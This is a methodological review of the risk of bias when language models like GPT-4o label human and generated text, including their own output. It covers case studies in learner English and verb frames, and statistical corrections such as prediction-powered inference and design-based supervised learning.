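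Dietz and colleagues, some of whom work in industry, take a middle position. They accept automatic judgments if researchers have recently checked them against human judgments and can show that the judge did not influence the systems being judged. They describe how the design company Canva used a language model to invent both documents and the queries a user might type to find them again. The correct answer to each query was known from the start, the search system contained no language model, and tests with real users followed.

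The results from simulated search systems apply most directly to linguistic studies that use an answer key. If GPT-4o labelled the metaphors in a corpus and a researcher then used those labels to test GPT-4o as a metaphor annotator, its score would be inflated in the same way. The size of the inflation doesn't apply to comparisons of frequencies, because the search systems sorted their output by the judge's labels, whereas a model that writes an interview has no access to the labels it will later receive.

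### GPT-4o among the generators it labels

Gao and colleagues' study of learners' English is a frequency comparison of this kind, in which GPT-4o was both the annotator and one of the five generators. It compared 4,250 human transcripts from ICNALE, a corpus of Asian learners of English, with 2,600 dialogues written by the models. The study covered speakers of Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Thai and Urdu.

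Each generator imitated these learners with and without help, which consisted of notes on the native language and sample conversations in it with English translations. The instructions also called for typical mistakes, such as *He have*, and fillers like *um* and *how to say*.

The distance between human and generated dialogues is a measure from information theory. It equals the amount of information a speaker's native language gives about their use of a feature in English, minus the same quantity for the model's imitation. A distance of zero is meant to indicate a perfect imitation.

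Taken literally, the formula could give a difference of zero even when the model imitated learners wrongly. Suppose Korean learners used many modal verbs and Thai learners few, and a model reversed the pattern. Native language would be equally informative about modal verb use in both corpora, so the difference would be zero. The formula could also produce negative values, but the paper reports none, so the researchers may have calculated something slightly different. Their plots compare how many times a feature occurs per dialogue, which is easier to interpret.

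Information about the native language usually brought GPT-4o's dialogues closer to the human ones. These are the distances for Japanese:

| Feature | Without native-language help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Tense agreement | 0.305 | 0.031 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.685 | 0.160 |
| Reference words (*she*, *him*) | 0.695 | 0.183 |
| Speech acts | 1.894 | 1.154 |
| Quantifiers and numerals | 0.090 | 0.104 |

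Across eight features and seven languages, the distance fell in 45 of 56 cases. Seven of the 11 exceptions came from quantifiers and numerals, which became less human-like in every language.

#### Did GPT-4o favour itself?

If GPT-4o's labels were systematically biased in favor of its own dialogues, those dialogues should appear closer to human speech than the other generators' dialogues. The appendix to the study by Gao and colleagues gives the distance from human speech for all five generators. The averages below cover the dialogues written with native-language help.

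| Generator | Closest to human text, out of 56 | Average distance | Average without speech acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5, plus a tie | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5, plus a tie | 0.24 | 0.12 |

GPT-4o ranks in the middle. On quantifiers and numerals, its dialogues were never the closest when the generators had help, and without help they were closest only for Japanese. This counts against a simple bias towards its own output.

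The table also conflicts with the paper's summary, which describes Llama 3 8B as the worst performer. That description may refer to how little the extra information helped Llama, since its distance fell in only 31 of the 56 cases. Small gaps between generators deserve little weight, because the main text and the appendix give slightly different distances for quantifiers and disagree on whether DeepSeek or Qwen is closest to the human speakers for Thai.

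GPT-4o could hardly have controlled these results. It marked features in dialogues without being given the distances, and marking more modal verbs in its own text could have moved that text towards the human pattern or away from it. The middling rank is therefore little evidence about the more likely problem, that GPT-4o labelled some texts more accurately than others.

A difference in GPT-4o's detection rate between human and generated dialogues could change the ranking. Suppose human learners use ten modal verbs per dialogue, and GPT-4o finds 80% of them because transcribed speech is messy, but finds 95% of those in the tidier generated dialogues.

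| Text | True number per dialogue | Number GPT-4o finds |
|---|---|---|
| Human learners | 10 | 8.0 |
| Generator A | 10 | 9.5 |
| Generator B | 8.4 | 8.0 |

Generator A imitates the learners perfectly but seems to overuse modal verbs, while generator B seems to match them perfectly. GPT-4o treats both generators alike here, so the error would occur even without any self-preference.

#### How the generated dialogues were checked

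The human check cannot rule this out. Three doctoral students reviewed GPT-4o's annotations for a random 15% of the dialogues and marked each annotation right or wrong, which gave the accuracy of 84.1%. They found recurring errors, especially in noun–verb collocations. In *a little bit trouble*, for example, GPT-4o had marked *trouble* as part of a collocation. The researchers say the second review, with revised prompts, showed better accuracy for these features, but give no figure. The 84.1% therefore applies to prompts that they did not use for the final analysis.

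Neither the paper nor its appendix reports accuracy separately for human and generated dialogues. The paper describes the accuracy check alongside the human corpus, before introducing the generated dialogues, so the sample may have contained only human speech. The paper's only statement about labelling the generated dialogues is that all experiments used the revised prompts. A review of existing annotations also would not show whether GPT-4o missed more features in one corpus than in the other.

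There is reason to expect GPT-4o's accuracy to differ between the human and generated transcripts. The human transcripts contain one learner's answers, with false starts and repetitions such as *I think that I have I maybe have 70 or 75 points*. The generated learners speak in short turns with neat, deliberate mistakes, such as *It have many historical places*. An annotator could reasonably count *It have* as an instance of subject–verb agreement or skip it, because the codebook requires the verb to agree with its subject but the analysis counts how often the feature occurs, regardless of correctness. This choice matters more for the generated corpus, whose learners were instructed to make such mistakes.

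The same doubt affects the result for quantifiers. Gao and colleagues suggest that language models tend to write concise English and leave quantifiers out, producing *We bought apples* where a learner would say *some apples*. This is plausible, but the generated dialogues also contain phrases such as *many flower* and *about three year*. If GPT-4o often failed to annotate a quantifier before a noun with the wrong number, the distance would grow even if the generator left out no quantifiers.

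Speech acts have the largest distances and the vaguest definition. The codebook describes them as utterances with special functions, "such as assertions, questions, requests, or commands". Almost everything anyone says in an interview is an assertion or a question, so the codebook left GPT-4o to choose which ones to mark. Text length may also affect the distances. Human dialogues average about 376 tokens and generated ones about 517, and longer texts would contain more of most features. This would influence the distances if they come from counts per dialogue, as the plots do.

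The annotation prompt reduces the risk of bias by describing every text as coming from second-language speakers of English. This is false for the generated dialogues, but it does not reveal which texts a model wrote. Speaker names such as *Speaker B (L2, Thai)* could still reveal this if the script left them in.

GPT-4o's dialogues with and without native-language help have the same annotator and generator, so a constant difference in accuracy between human and generated text is less likely to explain a large drop, such as the one from 0.305 to 0.031. The difference in accuracy could still contribute, because the prompts with help may also have changed how many mistakes the dialogues contain. The ranking of the five generators has much less support than this comparison, since the gaps between generators are small and nobody has measured how accurately GPT-4o labels each generator's dialogues.

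### A generated corpus labelled by a relative

Morgan and Flinker used generated text to estimate how often each English verb occurs in each frame, for use in experiments on language processing. They treated the generated sentences as a substitute for natural English and hoped that the difference between model and human text was small, but circularity could hide that difference.

GPT-4o-mini received 100 prompts, each with a short context such as *on the tennis court* and a list of 476 verbs, and had to write a sentence for every verb. That should give 47,600 sentences, but the paper reports 64,589 and elsewhere describes the corpus as over 45,000. GPT-4o then reduced each sentence to the verb's arguments and labelled them. After cleaning, 61,427 sentences remained.

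#### What the expert check tests

An expert linguist labelled 300 of the generated sentences, 100 each for *realize*, *believe* and *loan*. GPT-4o gave the same frame as the linguist for 79% of them, compared with 69% for the Berkeley parser and 59% for the older Stanford parser. For *loan*, GPT-4o matched the linguist on 74% of sentences.

This check of the labels is stronger than a review because the linguist labelled the sentences from scratch. But it covers three of the 476 verbs, and the researchers chose those three as representative rather than at random. Only one linguist labelled the sentences, so the check does not measure how much two people would disagree. It contains no human-written sentences, so it cannot establish how accurate GPT-4o would be on ordinary text. It also does not test whether GPT-4o-mini uses verbs as people do, so the corpus could differ from human English even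 if every label were correct.

#### What the fit to human counts tests

For evidence about the corpus, Morgan and Flinker compared their estimates with Gahl and colleagues' hand counts from American English. They used r², the share of the variation between verbs in the hand counts that their estimates account for.

| Frame | Example | GPT-4o | Berkeley parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No object, or only a prepositional phrase | *help arrived* | 0.61 | 0.34 |
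| Infinitive or similar clause | *refused to try* | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Full clause | *believe that you can do it* | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Object | *threatens the region* | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Particle and object | *pick up your clothes* | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Object and clause | *tell your mother she's welcome* | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Particle | *clean up* | 0.11 | 0.04 |

GPT-4o's labels fit the human counts better than the other program's for every frame, though only very slightly for two. Both programs labelled the same generated sentences, so the difference must come from the labels, not the corpus.

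The fit depends on both the corpus and the labels, so a poor fit could come from either. Even the second-best frame leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. Morgan and Flinker's conclusion that the results validate both steps of their method is too strong. A correlation also does not detect bias that affects all verbs alike. If the estimates for a frame were exactly twice the human frequencies for every verb, r² would still be 1.

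Errors in the two steps can also cancel. Suppose people follow a certain verb with a clause 30% of the time and GPT-4o-mini does so 40% of the time. If GPT-4o recognised only three-quarters of those clauses, the estimate would be 30%, matching the human rate even though both the corpus and the labels were wrong.

GPT-4o's counts could also fit the human counts for a more circular reason. GPT-4o has probably learned from its training text which frames each verb prefers. If it chose the usual frame whenever a sentence was unclear, its counts would partly reflect that knowledge instead of the sentences, and would fit the human counts better than the sentences alone justified. GPT-4o labelled most sentences for the three verbs correctly in the expert check, which limits the possible size of this effect, but it could still have occurred in the remaining fifth of the labels.

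A direct test of the corpus needs human labels on both sides of the comparison. The expert's labels for *realize* and *believe* would allow a small version, because a researcher could compare the frequencies from those labels with the ones from Gahl and colleagues without involving GPT-4o. The paper doesn't report this comparison. With 100 sentences per verb, it would reveal only large differences.

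#### The reviewer's objection

An anonymous reviewer raised the problem of circularity. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o belong to the same family, so the generated sentences may follow patterns that GPT-4o predicts well, which would make them unusually easy for it to parse. Morgan and Flinker reply that they used two models to reduce this risk and that the models differ in size and probably in training. They concede that some overlap is likely and plan to repeat the labelling with a model from another family, such as Llama 3.

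Generating the sentences with GPT-4o-mini is weak protection against circularity, because it has so much in common with GPT-4o. The similarity would be harmless or even useful for the database of verb frequencies, since GPT-4o only has to label GPT-4o-mini's sentences correctly. But it matters for the broader claim that GPT-4o outperforms established parsers. The Berkeley parser was trained on sentences written by people, so generated sentences may give GPT-4o an advantage that it would lose on a human corpus.

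Comparisons with other human data do not settle whether GPT-4o has an advantage on text from its own model family. For verbs such as *accept*, which can take an object or a clause, GPT-4o's estimates fit one older set of human norms clearly better than the Berkeley parser's did (r² of 0.47 against 0.32), but fit another hardly any better (0.39 against 0.38). All of these estimates come from the same generated sentences, so any such advantage would affect both comparisons. Running GPT-4o and the parsers on human-written sentences that linguists have already analysed would show whether its ten-point lead over the Berkeley parser holds.

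## Correcting the estimates and choosing an independent annotator

Researchers can use the human labels that measure an annotator model's accuracy to correct its counts as well. This can remove the bias from a comparison of human and model text, but only if people have labelled random samples of both. The corrected result is much less precise than one would expect from the number of machine labels.

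### Two ways to correct a frequency

Labelling errors turn a true frequency p into an observed frequency q. If the researcher knows the annotator's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), simple algebra reverses this:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language models that grade answers, and adds a confidence interval.

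In the earlier example of unequal sensitivity, the feature occurs in 30% of sentences in both corpora, but the annotator marks it in 30.5% of human sentences and 32.9% of model sentences. The formula corrects both figures to 30%, using (0.305 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 with the human-text error rates and (0.329 − 0.05) ÷ 0.93 with the model-text error rates.

The formula doesn't give a usable estimate when the observed frequency is lower than the false positive rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked automated agents for defects and flagged none in a batch where people confirmed 23. The corrected number of defects was zero or less. A linguist could have the same problem with a rare construction, because if the annotator misses every case, there is no count to scale up.

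Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that makes no assumptions about the annotator. Each label counts as 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. For a frequency, the estimate is:

corrected frequency = mean of all model labels + mean of (human label − model label) in the validation sample

The validation sample must be drawn at random from the same corpus. In the example, the annotator misses the feature in 3.0% of human sentences and wrongly marks it in 3.5%, so it overcounts by 0.5 percentage points. In model text, it misses the feature in 0.6% of sentences and wrongly marks it in 3.5%, so it overcounts by 2.9 points. The table assumes 10,000 machine-labelled sentences and 500 human labels per corpus. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance.

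| | Human text | Model text |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 30.5% | 32.9% |
| Average correction | −0.5 points | −2.9 points |
| **Corrected frequency, on average** | **30.0%** | **30.0%** |
| Standard error, prediction-powered | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Standard error, Rogan–Gladen | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Standard error, 500 human labels alone | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

The false gap of 2.4 points disappears on average, though any single pair of samples will leave some difference by chance. For the human text, a researcher without machine labels would need about 1,400 human labels to reach the same precision.

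Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the prediction-powered estimate is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also give its variance, the square of the standard error. With n machine-labelled and m human-labelled sentences, it is:

variance = q(1 − q) ÷ n + [error rate − (q − p)²] ÷ m

With human labels alone, the variance is p(1 − p) ÷ m. The machine labels therefore help when their error rate is well below p(1 − p). In the human text, the error rate is 6.5% and p(1 − p) is 21%.

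Rare features often fail this test. If the true frequency is 5%, the same annotator has an error rate of 5.25%, which is higher than p(1 − p), at 4.75%. The standard error is then 1.05 points with the correction and 0.97 with the human labels alone, so the machine labels make the estimate slightly worse. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the machine labels a weight, λ, estimated from the data. Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. Here the best λ is about 0.46, which lowers the standard error to 0.76 points.

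### Why each corpus needs its own sample

If the researcher validates only human text and subtracts 0.5 points from both corpora, the frequencies become 30.0% and 32.4%, and the whole false gap of 2.4 points remains. Pooling 250 sentences from each corpus into one sample also leaves the gap unchanged, because the researcher then subtracts 1.7 points from both. Applying the human-text error rates to both corpora in the Rogan–Gladen formula enlarges the gap to 2.8 points, because the formula divides it by 0.85.

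Reusing error rates avoids the expense of new human labels, but it assumes that the rates are constant, which is especially doubtful when one corpus is human-written and the other generated. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a model's judgements of 65,704 pairs of review items with Rogan–Gladen, using a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 estimated from 164 labelled pairs. It lists the assumption of constant rates as a limitation.

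In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how much a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the text. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B marked answers by two smaller models as right or wrong. The table gives sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

| Subject and judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
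|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences in mathematics could be due to chance, but those in biology are too large for that. One comparison using shared error rates ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence. In a simulation where the judge's score was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave a result further from the truth than no correction did.

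These differences come from marking exam answers, so their size may not carry over to linguistic annotation, but they show that the problem in the invented example occurs with real models. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's score for each model separately and treating a small difference as necessary but not sufficient to justify sharing error rates across models.

Both corrections also require human annotators to label the data without seeing GPT-4o's labels. If they see those labels and accept the wrong ones, the average difference between human and model labels moves towards zero, so the correction shrinks even though GPT-4o's errors remain.

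### Design-based Supervised Learning

Many studies need to do more than compare two frequencies. A linguist may want to know whether generated text contains more requests after controlling for topic and sentence length, which calls for a regression with the label as the outcome. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck et al., 2023) introduced Design-based Supervised Learning (DSL) for such analyses.

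The researcher first draws texts for human labelling, with a known chance of selection for every text. A statistical program then learns to predict the human label from the machine label and other information, such as the source. To keep it from being tested on its own training data, the researcher splits the corpus into parts and predicts each part with a program trained on the others. Every text then gets a corrected label:

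- **Not labelled by people:** the prediction.
- **Labelled by people:** the prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection.

Suppose the program predicts 0.8 for a sentence that had a 1 in 20 chance of selection. If people label it a request, the corrected label is 0.8 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8. If they do not, it is 0.8 − 0.8 × 20 = −15.2. These values fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because each selected sentence also represents 19 similar ones that nobody checked. The regression on the corrected labels is right on average in large samples, even if both the machine labels and the predictions are biased.

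Most importantly, the researcher must know each text's chance of being selected for human labeling, and that chance can never be zero. The chance can differ between texts, which helps with rare features. For example, a linguist could check one in five of the sentences GPT-4o marked and one in fifty of the rest. Checking only the marked sentences would leave the rest with no chance of selection. The human labels must also be correct, and the whole corpus must be available when sampling starts.

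In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected machine labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested DSL on real data, including 17 collections labelled by Google's Flan-UL2. With 100 human labels from about 500 texts, the typical error in the estimated frequency of misinformation was 9.2 percentage points for the machine labels, 5.0 for the human labels alone and 4.3 for DSL. For toxic language, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the errors were 34.9, 5.0 and 4.9 points. DSL removed the large bias in both cases, but so did using the human labels alone. How much precision DSL adds to the human labels depends on how good the machine labels are.

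### Confidence-Driven Inference

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) presents Confidence-Driven Inference, a method that aims to get more from each human label by choosing the texts more carefully. It was tested mainly with GPT-4o, which labels every text and gives a probability that each label is correct. As people label the first batches, a second program learns to predict GPT-4o's errors from its stated confidence. Texts with larger predicted errors are then more likely to be chosen for human labelling. The final estimate allows for these unequal chances and gives the machine labels a tuned weight, as *PPI++* does.

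The method assumes that the texts represent the population under study and that the researcher controls which ones people label. Neither GPT-4o's labels nor its stated confidence has to be accurate. Misleading confidence makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate remains unbiased in large samples.

The researchers measured the gain in effective sample size, which is the number of human labels that would give the same precision on their own. A gain of 30% means that 500 human labels combined with the machine labels give the same precision as 650 human labels alone. The comparison method chose texts at random and gave the machine labels full weight. The last column shows how often 90% confidence intervals from GPT-4o's labels alone contained the value from the full human-labelled data.

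| Quantity estimated | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, random choice | Intervals without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of *we* and similar words on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Effect of words like *proven* on a headline's stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news | 64% | 61% | 90% |

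GPT-4o's labels for the headlines agreed best with the human labels (kappa = 0.57), but the effect estimated from them alone was in the wrong direction.

The gains don't show how much the stated confidence contributed, because the two methods differ in how they choose texts and in whether they tune the weight. Tuning alone should prevent large negative gains like those in the politeness rows.

In a comparison of human and model text, using GPT-4o's confidence to choose which sentences people label could also leave one corpus with few human labels. If GPT-4o is more confident about generated sentences, people will mostly label human-written ones. Setting a separate number of human labels for each corpus avoids this.

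### What happened when researchers compared 21 strategies

Baumann and colleagues tested both methods in their study of wrong conclusions. They combined three ways to choose texts for human labelling (at random, by low confidence, or with the learned method above) with three ways to use the labels:

- analyse the human labels alone;
- use human labels where they exist and machine labels for the rest;
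- apply DSL or Confidence-Driven Inference.

For the strategies that use machine labels, they also tried three ways of choosing the model: picking one at random, always using GPT-4o, or using whichever model did best on the human-labelled texts. This made 21 strategies, which they tested with 25 to 1,000 human labels.

Replacing some machine labels with human ones hardly helped. In 30% to 38% of cases where the full human labels showed no difference, the mixed labels still showed one. Confidence-Driven Inference lowered this false positive rate to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also lowered it considerably. Using 100 human labels alone gave a rate of around 10%.

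However, the corrections missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points, because they increase the standard error. In the worked example, the standard error of the difference between the two corpora rises from below 0.7 points to about 1.6, so a real gap of 2 points would be significant only about a quarter of the time. Without a correction, though, the false gap of 2.4 points would be significant about 95% of the time. The uncorrected analysis misses few differences partly because it reports so many. Baumann and colleagues describe the missed effects as a statistical trade-off, not a failure of the methods.

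More surprisingly, using 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall risk of a wrong conclusion of about 20%, lower on average than any strategy that used a language model. This conflicts with the worked example, where the machine labels make the estimate more precise, and with the theory that the tuned weight should keep them from making the estimate worse.

The size of the datasets may explain part of the conflict. Many held only a few hundred or a few thousand texts, and the test allowed people to label up to 70% of a dataset. When people label that much, the machine labels add little because few texts remain. The theory also describes large samples, and in small samples, dividing by small selection probabilities can make an estimate unstable. A linguist with 500 human labels and 10,000 accurately labelled sentences is better placed to gain from a correction, but Baumann and colleagues did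 not report that case separately.

Their results still support calculating the answer from the human labels alone, as a check, and reporting it beside the corrected one. They also found that machine labels from a strong model can reduce the risk when very few human labels are available. Choosing the model by its performance on the human-labelled texts lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. GPT-4o was already the best choice in 49% of cases.

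A search found no direct reply to this part of the study. The researchers thank Gligorić and Zrnic, who helped develop Confidence-Driven Inference, among others, for comments on earlier drafts.

### Newer estimators

Later work confirms that no single correction is always best. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared DSL with prediction-powered inference. Both generally gave better estimates than human labels alone, and their advantage tended to grow with the size of the dataset. On one misinformation dataset, however, DSL did worse than human labels alone at every sample size. The researchers found no property of the data, such as low agreement between the model and the experts, that would have predicted this.

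For a simple yes-or-no label, a better formula can add little precision. Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, *PPI++* with the best weight already reaches the highest precision possible without further assumptions or information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds assumptions as constraints on a maximum-likelihood estimate, which consists of the frequency and error rates that make the observed labels most probable.

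*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) keeps the probability that the model gives to every possible label, so a sentence at 0.55 for *request* no longer counts the same as one at 0.99. The paper reports that this can materially change the precision of a corrected regression. The method suits models that report these probabilities, but GPT-6 Astra does not report them.

Another extension deals with errors by the human annotators. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026), coders label the first sample and an adjudicator settles the correct label for part of it, again selected with known probabilities. The method uses the adjudicated labels to correct for the coders' errors, then uses the corrected labels to correct for the model's errors. This could suit features such as rhetorical moves, but it cannot help if the codebook doesn't determine a correct answer.

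Ready-made software exists for most of these methods. Fang and colleagues list packages, including *dsl* for R, and note whether each corrects errors in outcomes, predictors or both. A comparison of human and model text normally needs one that corrects errors in outcomes, because the label is the outcome and the predictor (whether a human or a model wrote the text) is known.

### Annotators that are independent of the generator

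These corrections work even if GPT-4o labels its own text, as long as people have labelled a random sample of that text. An independent annotator is still useful because it removes self-preference as a likely cause of a result, and when it disagrees with GPT-4o about a sentence, one of them has mislabelled it. Yang and Wang describe choosing a model as implicitly choosing an error profile, so the aim is to find an annotator whose errors do not depend on who wrote the text.

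#### A rule-based grammar

An annotator that linguists wrote by hand is the least related to any generator. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) uses one such annotator, the English Resource Grammar, a large set of explicit rules that a computer applies to whole sentences. The paper compares opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with versions by six models from the LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral families, each given the headline and the first three words.

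The human text contained a wider variety of syntactic constructions than any model's text. It had more participial clauses (*having tried that*), while the models produced more relative clauses and questions. Self-preference cannot explain these results, because the grammar used for annotation did not generate any of the texts.

The grammar can still fail more often on one corpus than on the other. It analyses about 94% of reasonably well-edited English overall, but coverage may have differed between the two corpora. One result is consistent with lower coverage of the human text. A sample of 25,000 human sentences contained about 165,000 constructions that join a word to its complement, such as a verb to its object, compared with about 225,000 in the same number of generated sentences, even though the human sentences were longer on average. Human journalists may also just use fewer of these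 constructions. Counting the sentences the grammar failed to analyse in each corpus would help distinguish the two explanations.

Few linguists can use this option. The researchers say the English grammar is the only one of its kind large enough to handle news text, and a grammar of sentence structure does not label metaphors or speech acts.

#### A trained parser

Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, had already analysed the same news texts with the parser Stanza. They found, for example, that nouns made up 19.7% of the words and punctuation marks in human text and 17.4% to 17.9% in generated text. Auxiliary verbs made up 3.8% in human text and 5.4% to 6.0% in generated text.

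Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues justify their choice of parser by citing research that found it highly accurate on English news. The generated paragraphs imitate news, but that research does not show that the parser is equally accurate on them. Parsers tend to make more mistakes on long sentences, and 12% of the human sentences were longer than 40 words, compared with 4% to 5% of the generated ones. The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing grammatical distances only between sentences of similar length. The same step would help with other features.

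Both studies found that the models used more numbers and expressions of quantity. The studies are more convincing together because one used a hand-written grammar and the other a trained parser, which should make different kinds of errors. However, they analysed the same texts, so their agreement is evidence that the labels are accurate, but not that other models or genres would show the same pattern.

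#### A model from another family

For features that no parser can label, the usual alternative to GPT-4o is a model from another developer. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model family for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test, but warn that bias may remain because developers train on overlapping text.

An unrelated model can also label different generators' text with different accuracy. In Fiedler's test, Mistral Large, which is unrelated to either model whose answers it marked, was far less accurate on Gemma 3's biology answers than on Qwen's. The Gemma judge had the same problem, so replacing one judge with the other would not have removed the difference, and their agreement could have made a wrong result look reliable.

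#### A panel of models

Dietz and colleagues consider a panel more robust. Several models vote on each label, and the vote of any model related to the system under test does not count. This makes sense for scoring one system at a time, but it can introduce a new error when comparing frequencies between corpora. If GPT-4o's vote counts for human text but not for its own text, different panels have labelled the two corpora. Researchers should instead use the same panel for every corpus and exclude any model related to any of the generators.

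The choice of panel members also affects the result. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's members altered 18.5% of pairwise comparison outcomes, relative to a panel balanced across four model families. Even the balanced panel gave the human answer only 57% of the time on 266 pairs where two people agreed without knowing the source. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 42% of the time.

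Voting helps less when models make the same errors. Suppose each of three annotators mislabels 10% of sentences. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If half of each annotator's errors fall on the same sentences, the majority is wrong on 5.8%, and adding more models that share those errors would not bring this below 5%. If the shared errors are more common in one corpus than in another, voting will produce a false difference between them, just as a single annotator would.

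There is evidence that models' errors overlap, although little of it concerns linguistic labels. Awuni and colleagues cite Kohli (2026), who found that correlated errors reduce the effective diversity of a panel, and Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that judges favour models that behave like themselves. The agreement between Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment also suggests overlap. None of these results shows what share of GPT-4o's errors another model also makes on a particular feature. A researcher can measure this directly by counting how often both models give the same wrong label in the human-labelled sample.

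### A minimal design for comparing human and model text

The following design is enough for a study of one feature in two corpora. With more generators, each one needs its own human-labelled sample.

1. Fix the codebook, annotator model, prompt and statistical test before labelling the main data, and develop the prompt on sentences that will not be used again. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices in advance and reporting every combination of model and prompt tried.

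2. Give all sentences neutral identifiers, remove speaker names and file names that reveal the source, and mix the two corpora in random order. The annotator model and the people should both work from this mixed list.

3. Draw a random sample from each corpus and have people label it without seeing the model's answers. With error rates like those in the worked example and 10,000 sentences per corpus, about 380 human labels in each give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points. Human labels alone would require about 1,300 in each. At ten seconds a sentence, the rate Morin and Marttinen Larsson assumed for *consider*, one person could label both samples of 380 in little more than two hours. Rhetorical moves would take far longer.

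4. Have a second person label at least part of both samples independently. If the two people often disagree, revising the codebook should come before any correction. Passing a replacement test does not make the correction unnecessary.

5. Report the table of human and model labels separately for each source, with sensitivity, specificity and their margins of error.

6. Correct each corpus with its own sample. Report the observed difference, the corrected difference and the difference from the human labels alone. If only the observed difference is significant, the study has not established that the two corpora differ. It has not shown that they are the same either, since the corrected estimate may be too imprecise to detect a small gap.

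7. Label both corpora again with a second annotator that is unrelated to the generators, such as a parser for grammatical features or another developer's model for speech acts. Validate it on the same human-labelled samples, and count the errors it shares with the first annotator in each corpus.

8. Save the texts, prompts, exact model versions, raw replies, human labels and each sentence's chance of selection. If the annotator model reports label probabilities or stated confidence, collect them during the original run.
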